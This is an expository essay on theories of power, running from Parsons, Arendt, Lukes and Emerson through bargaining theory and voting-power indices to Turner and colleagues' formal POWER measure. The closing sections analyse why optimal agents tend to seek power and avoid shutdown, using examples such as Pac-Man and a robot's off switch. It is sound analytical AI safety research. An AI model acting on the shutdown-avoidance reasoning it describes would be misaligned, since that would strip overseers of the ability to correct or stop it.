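Parsons could answer that the council has power in his sense only if it pursues a collective goal. But the head of the council will presumably say that his garden wall is for the good of the island, and Read objects that Parsons's theory gives no way to distinguish a goal people really share from a private one presented as shared. Read compares Parsons to an economist who can track a country's total output but can say nothing meaningful about the median household's income.

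This gap can be very large. The sociologist Michael Mann drew on Parsons's theory to explain how the first states arose around 3000 BC, in Mesopotamia, Egypt and elsewhere. In his account, these states created an enormous amount of new collective power, but he speculates that most of their inhabitants lost by it because they could not leave.

Chazel (1964), in *Réflexions sur la conception parsonienne du pouvoir et de l'influence*, criticised the comparison of power with money. He argued that power is a concrete capacity that rests on command of force and exists before anyone recognises it as lawful. He added that money is an instrument people use in their relations, whereas power establishes a hierarchical relation of its own. A shopkeeper can accept a customer's coin without having to obey the customer, but a resident who accepts the council's authority has to obey the council.

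Giddens's objection shows that a rise in a society's total power does not imply a rise in the power of its members. It does not show that the total is fixed, and Giddens did not claim that it was. The council can do something that nobody could do before, even though the residents have to take orders from it. In *The Constitution of Society* (1984), Giddens described power as the means of getting things done and criticised Bachrach and Baratz for keeping a zero-sum conception. His objection also does not show that Mills was right about America, since a small group may or may not dominate a society whose total power can grow.

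Critics have also accused Parsons of disavowing democracy and putting the smooth working of society above individual freedom. Gerhardt (2017) defends him against these charges in *Confrontations and Controversies in the Theory of Talcott Parsons*. Giddens's objection would stand even if her defence fully succeeded, because a convinced democrat could also measure a society's total power and overlook who has it.

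Elections can connect total power to the power of individuals. Read cites a 2010 article in which the political theorist Mark Haugaard argued that democratic power is positive-sum even though the losers have to obey the winners. The losers keep their capacity to act and may win next time, which gives both sides a reason to preserve the rules. Read points out that this depends on the losers having a real chance of winning. A minority that loses every election has the right to vote, but it is doubtful whether the system increases its power.

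### Acting in concert

Hannah Arendt, like Parsons, thought that people create power together, but she was much less interested in how much of it there is. In *On Violence* (1970), she defined power as the human ability "not just to act but to act in concert". It belongs to a group and lasts only as long as the group stays together. A politician is "in power" only because a number of people support him and let him act in their name.

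Arendt contrasted power with violence, which depends on implements rather than numbers. One man with a machine gun can make a crowd obey him, but she did not think this gives him power. In her view, violence can destroy power but can never create it. She called the two opposites, though she admitted that they usually appear together. Even a ruler who governs by terror needs secret police and informers who cooperate with him. The official who can have people arrested also depends on cooperation, since she could arrest hardly anyone if all her officers refused to go.

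Arendt could thus explain how American forces in Vietnam, despite far superior weapons, failed against poorly equipped but well-organised guerrillas. But Read objects that the guerrillas also used violence very effectively. Their organisation was part of what made it effective. If power is the ability to act in concert, it is hard to see why it should exclude the ability to fight in concert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related criticism by Jürgen Habermas, who argued that Arendt's definition excludes strategic power, in which one party imposes its will on another. When the official's officers arrest a man, their cooperation counts as power in Arendt's sense, but the control it gives them over him does not.

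A group's gain can also come at the expense of people outside it. In Machiavelli's account of Rome, as Read interprets it, the Senate and the people could both gain power, but only by cooperating to conquer someone else. The result looks positive-sum if one counts only Romans.

Arendt also wrote that the power of people acting together "vanishes the moment they disperse". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that power is an ability. Trade union members who have gone home for the weekend can still call a strike on Monday, so their employer has reason to take that into account even while they are apart.

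### Ability and ableness

In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), the philosopher Peter Morriss argued at length that power is an ability. He warned against two errors named by the philosopher Anthony Kenny. One, the exercise fallacy, equates power with its exercise. Counting successes in New Haven invites this error, because a group that won no disputes may not have tried. Russell's definition, taken literally, also invites it, because it refers to the effects someone produces, not those he could produce.

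The vehicle fallacy equates power with the resources behind it. Whisky's power to make people drunk comes from the alcohol in it, but that power is an ability, distinct from the alcohol itself. A rifle does not give its owner the power to shoot deer if he cannot aim or there are no deer. Dahl had made a similar point when he called the base of power inert. Resources are often good evidence of power, and sometimes the only evidence a researcher has, but inferring power from them can fail, as it did in Vietnam.

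Morriss also distinguished ability, which is what someone could do under suitable conditions, from ableness, which is what they can do under the conditions they actually face. Poor people have the ability to eat caviar because they are physically capable of it, but they lack the ableness because they cannot afford it. If a stronger castaway fences off the reef, the fisherman keeps his ability to fish but loses his ableness. Optimal value in a Markov decision process is closer to ableness, because it depends on which states the agent can reach from its current state.

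Morriss holds that people's lack of power can be grounds for criticizing a society even when nobody is exercising power over them. If they cannot feed themselves but could do so under different social arrangements, that counts against the present ones. The political theorist Keith Dowding calls it the "blame fallacy" to assume that if one party is powerless to do something, another must be powerful enough to stop it. The newcomer who cannot fish, for example, was hungry before he met the fisherman, so the fisherman did not cause his hunger.

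Morriss wrote that "Power, itself, is never constant-sum", though he accepted that in some circumstances one person can gain power only if another loses it. Read finds this answer too quick. He argues that the question hardly arises if power means only power-to, but becomes serious when one asks how one party's power-over affects another's power-to. Morriss reserved "power over" for cases in which someone's main aim is to push others around. The man who fenced off the reef may have wanted only more fish, yet he has reduced the fisherman's ableness and can now demand labour in return for opening the gate.

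### What Lukes conceded

In 1974, Lukes called Arendt's definition of power rationally defensible but out of line with what people traditionally meant by the word. He also objected that defining power as an ability would obscure the conflict involved when people exercise it over one another. In the second edition of *Power: A Radical View* (2005), he accepted that power is a capacity, "a potentiality, not an actuality". He defined social power as an agent's ability to bring about significant effects by furthering their own interests or affecting those of others, "whether positively or negatively".

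This makes power-over one kind of power, and domination one kind of power-over. The fisherman's skill is an ability that involves nobody else. The teacher who gets a pupil to read a useful book has power over the pupil without dominating him. The fisherman dominates the newcomer when he falsely tells him that reef fish are poisonous, because the lie secures the newcomer's labour at the newcomer's expense. Lukes's test for domination was whether A's power works against B's interests, which differs somewhat from Pettit's test of whether B can check A's interference.

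Read suggests a reason for the change. People who want to overthrow an oppressive order need power over their oppressors, and to some extent over one another during the struggle. If power always harmed those subject to it, they could only replace one set of dominators with another, which was not what Lukes hoped for.

Most of the 1974 view remains as an account of domination, including its three dimensions and the need for evidence of what B would otherwise have done or thought. But showing that A has power over B no longer shows that A harms B.

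Read thinks that the original definition required a zero-sum view in practice. This goes a little too far, because the definition implied that B loses but not that A gains an equal amount. For example, a tyrant can ruin a country and gain very little from it.

On the revised view, A can also dominate B while making B better off than he would be alone. In Haugaard's *The four dimensions of power* (2020), domination usually depends on some degree of empowerment, as when an exploited employee puts up with a job partly because he needs the wage. The newcomer who gathers firewood for his supper can do more than he could when he was starving, which is one reason he keeps working for a man who has lied to him about the fish.

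## Economic, social and voting power as dependence on others, 1946–1992

If a second fisherman washed up on the island and also wanted firewood, the first would have to offer better terms for it, even though he would be as strong and skilled as before. From the 1940s on, sociologists, economists and voting theorists developed measures of power that account for how one person's position changes with what somebody else can do.

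### Needing someone else

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to studies that rank the members of a community by how powerful they are, since one person may dominate a neighbour and defer to another. His account is relational, like Bachrach and Baratz's. Emerson, a sociologist, defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and held that it equals B's dependence on A:

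P(A over B) = D(B on A).

B's dependence on A rises with how much he cares about goals that A can help or hinder. It falls as those goals become easier to reach without A, taking into account any sacrifices the alternatives require. The newcomer is very hungry and knows nobody else with fish, so both factors make him highly dependent. Emerson left the question of how the two factors combine to later research, so his equation predicts whether A's power over B will rise or fall when B's alternatives change, but not by how much.

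Dependence usually runs both ways. A person who depends on a fisherman, for example, may have firewood that the fisherman wants. Emerson called the difference between A's power over B and B's power over A a power advantage. When this difference is zero, each can still have power over the other. Two inseparable friends may be able to talk each other into almost anything, while two casual acquaintances cannot, even though neither pair has a dominant member.

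Emerson's main example is two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with and so learn to take turns. Then a third child, C, moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A but not B. Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate B, even if none of them understood why. By his equation, B's power over A falls because A can now play with C, while A's power over B at first stays the same because B is as dependent on A as before.

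He derived four ways in which the relation could return to balance:

- B loses interest in playing together.
- B finds another playmate, who might be a new child or C himself.
- A comes to value B's company more, usually because B gives him status. Admiration works well here because it costs the giver little.
- A loses his alternative, because B and C agree to deal with him as one party.

Emerson saw trade unions as an example of the fourth. The second explains why borrowers who share a single lender quickly welcome a new one.

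B might also change his values so that meeting A's demands hurts less. Emerson called this cost reduction and distinguished it from the other four because it leaves B as dependent as before and still vulnerable to A's next demand. It resembles the contentment that interested Lukes, except that A need not have done anything to cause it.

Emerson also uses coalitions to explain authority. A dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty would side with the dean, but they would side with the lecturer if the order were to polish the dean's car. Other people thus enforce a limit on the dean's power, and Pettit thought the slave's master faced no such limit.

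Emerson reported two experiments that fit the theory. People conformed more to a group when they cared more about what it offered, and less when other groups would accept them.

### Dividing a gain

Bargaining theory supplies the numbers that Emerson's equation lacks. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how two rational people would share the benefits of cooperating if each knew the other's preferences and neither was the better negotiator. Suppose A and B can divide 100 coins if they agree on how. If they don't agree, each gets an outside option, which is what a party gets by walking away. Call these a and b. Nash's solution is the division, x for A and y for B, that makes the product of their gains as large as possible:

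(x − a)(y − b).

If both outside options are 20, an even split of the 100 coins gives each party a gain of 30, and the product of the gains is 900. A split of 60 and 40 gives 40 × 20 = 800, so the even split is better. If A finds other work that would pay him 60, a deal can gain the two only 100 − 60 − 20 = 20 coins in total. The product is largest when each gains 10, so A gets 70 and B gets 30. When both care only about money, each party receives his outside option plus half of what is left.

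A's new option costs B 20 coins, although A has given no orders, made no threats and never takes the other job. Nash assumed that neither person could affect the other's well-being without his consent, so B can lose only because A now needs him less. The child with one friend loses in the same way when that friend meets a third child.

Nash showed that people will maximise this product if their bargaining meets four conditions, each of which looks reasonable on its own. The parties never settle for a deal if another would be better for both. If their positions are identical, they gain equally. The result doesn't depend on the units used to measure each person's satisfaction. If they would choose a certain deal from a long list, they would still choose it if some of the other deals were removed.

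Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced these conditions with a different set, which leads to another unique solution. Each party gains in proportion to the most he could have hoped to gain. In the example with the coins, this solution agrees with Nash's. But suppose both outside options are 20 again and a law forbids B to take more than 60. Nash's solution is still 50 and 50, because the law only removes deals that the parties would not have chosen. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives A 56 and B 44, because A could have hoped to gain 60 and B only 40. Losing options he would never have used therefore reduces B's power under Kalai and Smorodinsky's conditions, but not under Nash's.

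The figures above treat the outside option as what each person gets if the talks fail. In 1986, the economists Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky pointed out that an outside option may work differently if a party can take it only by leaving for good. Suppose A and B earn nothing while they haggle and would otherwise split the coins evenly. A can't credibly threaten to leave for 45, because he is already getting 50. If he could leave for 60, B would have to match that but need not offer more, so A would get 60 and B would lose 10 coins, not 20. A better outside option still never hurts the person who has it, but it may not help him until it is worth more than the deal he would otherwise get.

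*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations where the parties can threaten to harm each other. Suppose B's 20 comes from a vegetable garden, and A can commit himself to trampling it if they fail to agree. B's outside option falls to 0, and with A's at 20, A gets 60 and B gets 40. The garden survives, but B gets 10 coins less because A could destroy it. This is much closer to power-over than A's job offer was. The final divisions look similar because A ends up richer and B poorer in both, and the cases differ only in how A gained his advantage.

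### Prices and jobs

Economists usually measure a seller's market power by how far he can hold his price above marginal cost, which is the cost of supplying one more unit. Abba Lerner proposed in 1934 to express the gap as a share of the price:

(price − marginal cost) / price.

Suppose a ferryman charges 10 coins for a crossing and an extra passenger costs him 5. The measure, his markup as a share of the fare, is then 0.5. If he is charging the most profitable fare, it also equals 1 divided by the percentage of passengers he would lose by raising the fare 1 per cent, which here is 2 per cent. Suppose a bridge then opens a few miles upstream, so that a 1 per cent rise would drive away 5 per cent of his passengers. His most profitable markup falls to a fifth of the fare, which lowers the fare to 6.25 coins. Ferry passengers save 3.75 coins per crossing, even if they never use the bridge.

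Emerson wrote that his two sources of dependence were much like demand and supply. The passengers who have no other way across pay the most, and a new alternative reduces the ferryman's power over them even if they don't use it. Passengers can also lose more than he gains. If the fare is 10, someone who would pay only 7 stays home and misses a crossing worth more to her than it would cost him, and he earns nothing from her. A high markup doesn't prove that the ferryman is doing well, since he may need it to pay for the boat.

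Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, two American economists, argued around 1990 that employers have power over their workers even in a textbook competitive market, where nobody can hold a price above cost. An employer can specify hours of work in a contract, but specifying effort is much harder. So the employer relies on the threat of dismissal, which works only if the worker would lose something by being dismissed.

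Suppose a job pays 100 a day and a dismissed worker can start a similar one the next morning. Being fired costs him nothing. If the employer pays 120, and a dismissed worker would spend 20 days living on 40 a day before he found another job at that wage, being fired costs him 20 × 80 = 1,600, which gives him a good reason to work hard. But if every employer pays more than it needs to fill its jobs, more people want work than there are jobs. This surplus of workers makes losing a job costly, but it also makes each worker easy to replace, so an employer has little to fear from a worker's threat to quit.

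Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that an employer has no more authority over a worker than a customer has over her grocer, since either can only stop dealing with the other. The best answer to them is that the losses differ. A grocer who sells at cost loses nothing when one customer goes elsewhere, while the worker loses the 1,600, about two weeks' pay. A customer does have some power over a grocer who makes a large profit on her and could not easily replace her, so power depends on the size of the loss, not on whether the contract is for labour or groceries.

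If the employer cut the wage until dismissal cost the worker nothing, the worker would be poorer but harder to control. More generous unemployment pay would also make him harder to control, without making him poorer.

### Casting the deciding vote

Members of a committee depend on one another because a motion passes only if enough of them vote for it. Suppose party A has 50 seats, B has 49 and C has 1, and a motion needs 51 votes. A can pass a motion with either B or C, but B and C together fall one vote short. B and C are therefore useful to A in exactly the same circumstances, although B has 49 times as many seats.

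The Penrose–Banzhaf measure puts a number on this. It gives the probability that a member's vote will decide the outcome if every member votes yes or no on the toss of a coin. The other two parties can vote in four equally likely ways:

- A's vote decides unless both B and C vote no, so its chance is 3/4.
- B's vote decides only if A votes yes and C votes no, so its chance is 1/4.
- C's vote decides only if A votes yes and B votes no, so its chance is also 1/4.

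*A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) reports that Lionel Penrose introduced the measure in 1946. Most writers on voting overlooked his work, so several people reinvented parts of it, including the American lawyer John Banzhaf in 1965 and the sociologist James Coleman in 1971.

Penrose started from how often a member is on the winning side. In the example, B is on the winning side in five of the eight possible divisions. But a member whose vote never matters would still be on the winning side half the time by luck. Penrose corrected for this by doubling the rate of success and subtracting 1, which gives B 2 × 5/8 − 1 = 1/4, the same as its chance of deciding the outcome. Dahl's chameleon senator could not get a high score, because the calculation assumes that each member votes by tossing a coin, so no member can copy another.

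The measure also has the form of Dahl's formula. A bill passes with probability 1/2 if B votes yes and 1/4 if B votes no, and the difference is 1/4. Dahl lacked the second probability when he ranked the senators, but Penrose obtained it by assumption. The response here, however, is whether a bill passes rather than what another person does. B's 1/4 is therefore a power-to that exists only because of the other members and the rule that binds them.

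A country's number of votes can be a poor guide to its voting power. In the Council of Ministers of what became the European Union, the rules of 1958 gave France, Germany and Italy 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each, and Luxembourg 1, and a decision needed 12. Luxembourg could change the outcome only if the other countries cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number. Its vote therefore could not have affected any decision from 1958 to 1972. Luxembourg then gained power three times when new countries joined, which Felsenthal and Machover blame on later blunders in allocating votes.

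### What the average leaves out

Real parties do not vote at random. Suppose A and B are enemies and always vote against each other, while C still votes at random. Whenever A supports a bill, B opposes it, and C decides. C's chance of casting the deciding vote rises from 1/4 to 1/2, while B's stays at 1/4. C, with one seat, is now twice as likely to cast the deciding vote as B, with 49, even though the voting rules have not changed.

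The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis made this kind of objection to using the measure for the European Union, because it ignores what governments want and who sets the agenda. Axel Moberg, who knew the Council as a practitioner, added that its members negotiate until nearly everyone agrees. Felsenthal and Machover reply that the measure is meant to isolate the part of a country's influence that comes from the voting rule alone, not to describe how much influence the country has this year. They compare it to equality before the law, which people can have without being equally successful in court. Someone designing a constitution does not know what the members will want in thirty years, and should probably not favour those who happen to agree today.

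This reply is good if the question is what a rule grants, but weaker if the coin tosses are supposed to follow from ignorance. The economist Max Albert rejected the underlying principle that possibilities one knows nothing about are equally probable. Felsenthal and Machover answer that the principle leads to contradictions only when there are infinitely many possibilities, and a committee of three has only eight divisions. But ignorance can also be represented by assuming that every level of popularity for a bill, from 0 to 100 per cent, is equally likely, and that each party votes for the bill with that probability. The parties' chances of deciding then become 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Knowing nothing about the parties therefore does not settle which average to take, and the same difficulty arises when POWER averages over goals.

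If everyone votes at random in a large election, the chance that one vote decides the result is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. A voter in a state of four million is half as likely to decide her state's result as a voter in a state of one million. But if her state has four times as many votes in the national count and is about four times as likely to swing it, she has twice as much power as the voter in the smaller state. Banzhaf applied his method to the American Electoral College in *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (1968), and writers in this tradition have concluded that a state's weight should grow only with the square root of its population.

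Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Don't Work*, tested the assumption that people vote as if by coin toss against American and European elections, and rejected it. Large electorates produced close results less often than coin tosses would, and the chance of a decisive vote was roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of voters. A voter in a state with four times the population is then a quarter as likely to decide its result, which cancels the state's fourfold weight. On these figures, votes in proportion to population are basically fair. Defending the index as a measure of the rules alone doesn't remove this difficulty, because the recommendation to weight states by the square root of their population was meant to give actual citizens an equal say.

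*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports an experiment with results more favourable to the indices. Participants with different blocks of votes traded support in supervised online chat rooms, which kept out most other political pressures. Two standard indices reflected the power of the blocks, while shares of the vote did not. The two findings are compatible because the chat rooms removed the loyalties and shared opinions that made the elections differ from coin tosses.

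### Influence or a share of the prize

In 1954, before Banzhaf's work, the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different index. It considers every order in which members might join in support of a bill and counts how often each member's votes bring the total up to the quota, as Dubey and Shapley (1979) explain in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*. If A, B and C have 50, 49 and 1 seats, there are six orders. A's votes reach the quota in four of them, and B's and C's in one each, so the index is 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the same as in the calculation with a bill of unknown popularity.

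Felsenthal and Machover argue that the two indices, long treated as rival measurements of one thing, rest on different ideas of what members want from a vote. Penrose's index measures what they call I-power, a member's influence over whether a bill passes. Shapley and Shubik's measures P-power, a member's expected share of a fixed prize, as when parties form a government and divide the ministries. Coleman had objected in 1971 that most votes have no such prize. A decision to build a road, for example, brings its own benefits and costs, which the winners can't freely redistribute.

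The distinction affects whether power is constant-sum. If three members have one vote each and must be unanimous, each can decide the outcome only when both others vote yes, so each has a Penrose measure of 1/4. If two votes are enough, each decides whenever the others disagree, which gives 1/2. Changing from unanimity to majority rule therefore doubles everyone's influence over outcomes, but each member's expected share of a fixed prize stays at a third because the shares must add up to 1. Banzhaf's index divides each member's measure by the total, so it also gives a third under both rules and does not show the increase.

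Majority rule can give all three members more influence than unanimity does, but it protects each of them less, because the other two can pass a bill that harms him, which he could have blocked under unanimity. Coleman therefore separated the power to prevent action from the power to initiate it. Party A, for example, can stop every bill with its 50 seats but cannot pass one alone.

### How options become leverage

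A's strength in that committee comes partly from having two possible partners. If B asks too much for its support, A can turn to C. Suppose B and C form the coalition that Emerson described among the children, and agree always to vote together. A then needs their joint 50 votes for every bill and they need A's, so each side decides the outcome with probability 1/2. A's measure falls from 3/4 to 1/2, although A has lost no seats.

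But an agent can gain options without gaining any hold over those it deals with. Nash's solution shows what makes the difference. When the parties care only about money, B's share is

½ × (total from a deal − A's outside option + B's outside option).

B loses when A's outside option rises by more than the total they can produce together. Suppose A acquires a skill worth 40 coins. The effect on B depends on when A can use it:

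| A can use the new skill | Total from a deal | A's outside option | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (the starting point) | 100 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Only if he walks away | 100 | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| Whether or not they agree | 140 | 60 | 90 | 50 |
| Only if they agree | 140 | 20 | 70 | 70 |

A is better off in each of the last three rows. B loses only where A's skill can substitute for the deal with B, as a job elsewhere can. If A learns to mend his own clothes and can do so with or without the deal, B's position doesn't change. If A learns to steer a boat that takes two people to sail, B gains as much as A does.

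Even where B loses, A has leverage over the terms of a deal, which is less than control over B. B can refuse the 30 coins and take his own 20, and A could then do no more to him. The fisherman's position is stronger because the newcomer would go hungry if he refused. A vegetable garden of his own would give the newcomer a reason to bargain over the firewood, as long as the fisherman could not trample it.

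## POWER as an average over possible goals, 1979–2021

POWER measures what an agent's options are worth to it before anyone knows what it will want, whereas bargaining theory measures how those options change the deal it can get from someone else. Economists had worked out a simple version of the POWER calculation forty years earlier.

### Choosing before you know what you want

Kreps's *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979) studies a person who chooses a menu now and one item from it later. Someone who already knows what they will want cares only about the best item, so they value two menus combined no more than the better one alone. Kreps wanted to allow for people who value flexibility. They never consider a menu worse than a part of it, and they may prefer two menus combined to either one alone.

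Suppose the castaway is packing food for a trip tomorrow, when he is equally likely to be hungry or thirsty. A fish will be worth 10 to him if he is hungry and 2 if he is thirsty. A coconut will be worth 4 if he is hungry and 8 if he is thirsty. If he packs only fish, his expected value is (10 + 2)/2 = 6, and if he packs only coconuts, it is (4 + 8)/2 = 6. If he packs both, he can decide tomorrow which to eat, so his expected value is (10 + 8)/2 = 9.

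In general, the value of a menu is

Σ (probability of a taste) × (value of the best item for someone with that taste),

where the sum runs over all the tastes he might turn out to have. Kreps proved that a person chooses as if he were calculating this sum if his preferences among menus are consistent and meet two further conditions. One is that a larger menu is never worse. The other is that if some extra items add nothing to a menu, they also add nothing when the menu is longer. For example, if dried fish is no use to him when he has fresh fish, it is no use when he has fresh fish and coconuts.

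The theorem doesn't determine the probabilities, though. A second man might expect to be thirsty only one time in five but mind thirst much more. A coconut is worth 20 to him if he is thirsty and 2.5 if he is hungry, while a fish is worth 5 and 6.25. His three menus are worth 6, 6 and 9, the same as the first man's, so what they pack can't reveal the difference between them. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, notes that representations of this kind cannot separate a person's tastes from his beliefs about how likely they are, and addresses the problem by letting choices depend on outside information. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, had earlier shown how to identify the set of possible tastes by giving the person a richer set of menus to choose from.

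Kreps's probabilities describe one person's uncertainty about himself. Anyone who uses the same sum to measure how good a position is for agents in general has to choose the probabilities.

### The definition

In *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, Turner (2019) applied an average of this form to Markov decision processes. He wrote the first version alone and later revised it with four co-authors as *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

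Each item on the menu is now a whole future produced by a policy. Turner described a future by how much discounted time the agent spends in each state. With γ at 0.5, a castaway who wades from the beach to the reef and stays there spends 1 on the beach and 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 on the reef. Multiplying these figures by the rewards for the man who wants fish gives 1 + 4 = 5, as before. His optimal value is the value of the best future on the menu. Some futures, such as going back and forth between the beach and the reef, are never the only best choice for any goal, because a man who prefers the reef does better to stay there. Such futures never raise the agent's optimal value.

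Average optimal value over goals has two defects as a measure of power. First, it grows without limit as γ approaches 1, even for an agent with no choices. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A castaway who is permanently adrift collects the same reward at every step, and that reward averages 1/2 over goals. His average optimal value is therefore 5 when γ is 0.9 and 50 when γ is 0.99. Second, the average includes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent cannot affect.

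The corrected formula is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V*(s, γ) is the optimal value of state s, R(s) is the reward for being in it now, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the rewards from later steps. Their weights add up to γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns their total into an average reward per step. Under this definition, the man adrift has a POWER of 1/2 at any discount rate.

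### Three positions compared

Turner and colleagues calculate POWER for three kinds of position, again with rewards distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. A terminal state, such as being adrift, has a POWER of 1/2.

The castaway would be in a better position in a cave near a hut, because he could stay in either or move between them. Whatever his goal, he would settle in whichever suited it better. The larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3, so his POWER would be 2/3.

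Now replace the hut with a sandbank that he has to leave at once because the tide covers it. If he prefers the cave, he can still stay there. If he prefers the sandbank, he can only alternate. On the first, third and fifth steps he is in the better of the two places, which averages 2/3. On the second, fourth and sixth he is in the cave whatever he prefers, which averages 1/2. With discounting, this gives

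(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ),

or about 0.588 when γ is 0.9. Having somewhere else to go is worth much less if he can't stay there. For a man so impatient that he cares only about the next step, the sandbank is as good as the hut, and the formula approaches 2/3.

If the man can reach n places in one step and stay in any of them, POWER is n/(n + 1), the highest possible value for a world with n states. A second place adds 1/6, while a tenth adds less than 1/100, so escaping a position with no choices raises POWER more than adding one more choice to many. On the island with a beach, a reef and a raft, the beach has POWER 3/4 because all three are one step away. The reef has slightly less, about 0.74 when γ is 0.9, because the man must cross the beach to reach the raft.

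Having to wait for a choice also lowers its value. Suppose one path lets him choose between two places now, and another makes him wait one step and then choose among three. The first path gives 2/3. The second gives (1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4, which is larger only if γ is above 2/3.

POWER already counts whatever the agent could do later, so it can be hard to see how an agent ever gains any. Rob Miles raised this when Turner gave a talk in 2020 under his online name, TurnTrout. Miles asked whether an agent in a box that knows a good plan for getting out already has the power it would have outside. Turner agreed that this was a problem for thinking about power in terms of optimal value. In a world without chance, a perfectly patient agent can never raise its POWER, because it could already reach anything that it can reach from its next state. It can only avoid losing POWER. The formal definition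 of power-seeking therefore compares an agent's available actions by the average POWER of the states they lead to.

### What "most goals" means

Results for uniformly distributed rewards alone would be narrow, so Turner and his co-authors looked for comparisons that hold across many reward distributions. They take a goal and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states.

Suppose a patient castaway can turn left into a cave he can never leave, or right into a valley where he can settle in either of two huts. His goal assigns rewards of 5, 2 and 1 to the three places, and the walk doesn't matter. There are six ways to assign these rewards, each a different goal. The cave gets the 5 in two of them and a hut gets it in the other four, so turning right is better for four of the six goals. The count is the same for any three different rewards.

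In the paper, an inequality holds for "most" goals if, for every starting goal, at least as many rearrangements of that goal strictly favour one side as strictly favour the other. The same test applies to distributions of goals. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", since an even split passes and ties don't count. The theorems therefore add a condition under which, for at least some starting goals, strictly more rearrangements favour that side than the other.

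Turner and colleagues compare the rearrangements to voters with one vote each, but they acknowledge that AI designers may be much more likely to specify some goals than others. A theorem about most rearrangements does not by itself give the probability that a particular system will have a power-seeking goal.

### More options, more POWER

Proposition 6.6 gives a sufficient condition for position A to have at least as much POWER as position B for most distributions of bounded rewards, at every discount rate. The condition is that swapping the labels of some states turns every future from B that is strictly best for some goal into a future available from A.

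The cave with a hut passes this test against the cave with a sandbank. In either position, a man can stay where he is or go back and forth, but a man with a hut can also stay in the hut. That future is best for some goals and has no counterpart in the other position, so it meets the extra condition. When rewards are independent and follow the same distribution in every state, rearranging them among the states leaves their overall distribution unchanged. The cave with a hut then has more POWER outright, which agrees with the values of 2/3 with the hut and 0.588 with the sandbank.

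The match has to be exact, including its timing. A position with a thousand options two steps away doesn't pass the test when compared with a position that has one option one step away. For perfectly patient agents, a companion result drops this requirement and depends only on where they can end up.

Proposition 6.9 makes a similar comparison between two actions, say right and left. It requires that the futures after turning right include a relabelled copy of all the futures after turning left. Two conclusions then follow under separate conditions:

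- If the agent can never return to its starting point after turning left, turning right leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions.
- If the agent can reach the places beyond the two turnings only by taking one of them straight away, turning right is optimal at least as often for most distributions.

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Turner illustrated this with a trip to the grocery store. You can phone a friend to ask for a lift or to tell him you hate him. After the insult, you have all the same options as after the polite call, except the lift. So for most goals, staying on good terms is at least as good, however patient you are. The argument requires the other options to match, a condition Turner called "pretty delicate", and real choices will rarely meet it exactly. An insult might, for instance, end an unwelcome friendship, which the polite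 call would not.

### Avoiding shutdown

Turner and his co-authors connect POWER to the fear that an AI system would resist being switched off mainly through Corollary 6.14. It concerns agents that maximise their average reward per step over an endless future, so only their long-run behaviour matters. If such an agent can reach at least two different states and stay in each of them for ever, then for most goals, ending up doing something else is at least as likely to be optimal as settling in any particular one of these states. If there is a third such state, then for some goals a strict majority of the ways to rearrange the rewards among states favour doing something else. For example, suppose an agent's only long-run options are to settle in one of 100 states, each with a different reward. A given state will be the best option in only 1 per cent of the rearrangements of those rewards.

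This applies to any single state in which an agent might settle. A robot that can idle anywhere in a room will usually have a better place to end up than one particular spot on the floor, but it may still roll across that spot. Shutdown is different if it is a terminal state in the model, because the robot can't leave it. A robot that would do better elsewhere in the long run therefore has to avoid shutdown altogether.

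Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man with its scores removed. If Pac-Man turns left, a ghost eats him and the game stays on its final screen forever. If he turns right, he can reach thousands of other endings. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favor staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Turner for AXRP, pointed out that this depends on what the final screen shows. If it shows the board as it was when the player died, different deaths lead to different states. If it shows only "game over", every death leads to the same state, and there may be only one ending to choose. Turner agreed that in that case perfectly patient agents would not necessarily tend to prefer staying alive. He suggested looking instead at agents that are very patient but still discount the future.

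The same difficulty arises with a real off switch. A model might treat a robot that stops in the kitchen and one that stops in the hall as two different terminal states. Corollary 6.14 applies to each separately, but doesn't imply that the robot will avoid both. The conclusion is strongest when shutdown is a single state and the agent has many other ways to spend the rest of time. That may be a fair description of many systems, but the modeller has to assume it.

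### When POWER is a detour

An option can give an agent more POWER without being optimal for more goals. Suppose the castaway wants somewhere to settle and can choose between two paths. One leads up to a hilltop, where he can stay or continue down to a fork. The other goes straight to the fork, from which he can reach either of two coves.

If he is very patient, the hilltop has POWER close to 3/4, because he can reach three places from it, while the fork has 2/3. But if he likes one of the coves best, he should go straight to the fork, and with independent uniform rewards this happens two thirds of the time. Turner and colleagues use a small example with the same four numbers to prove that a choice with more POWER can be optimal for fewer goals. Their two choices have POWER of 3/4 and 2/3, and are optimal for one third and two thirds of the goals respectively.

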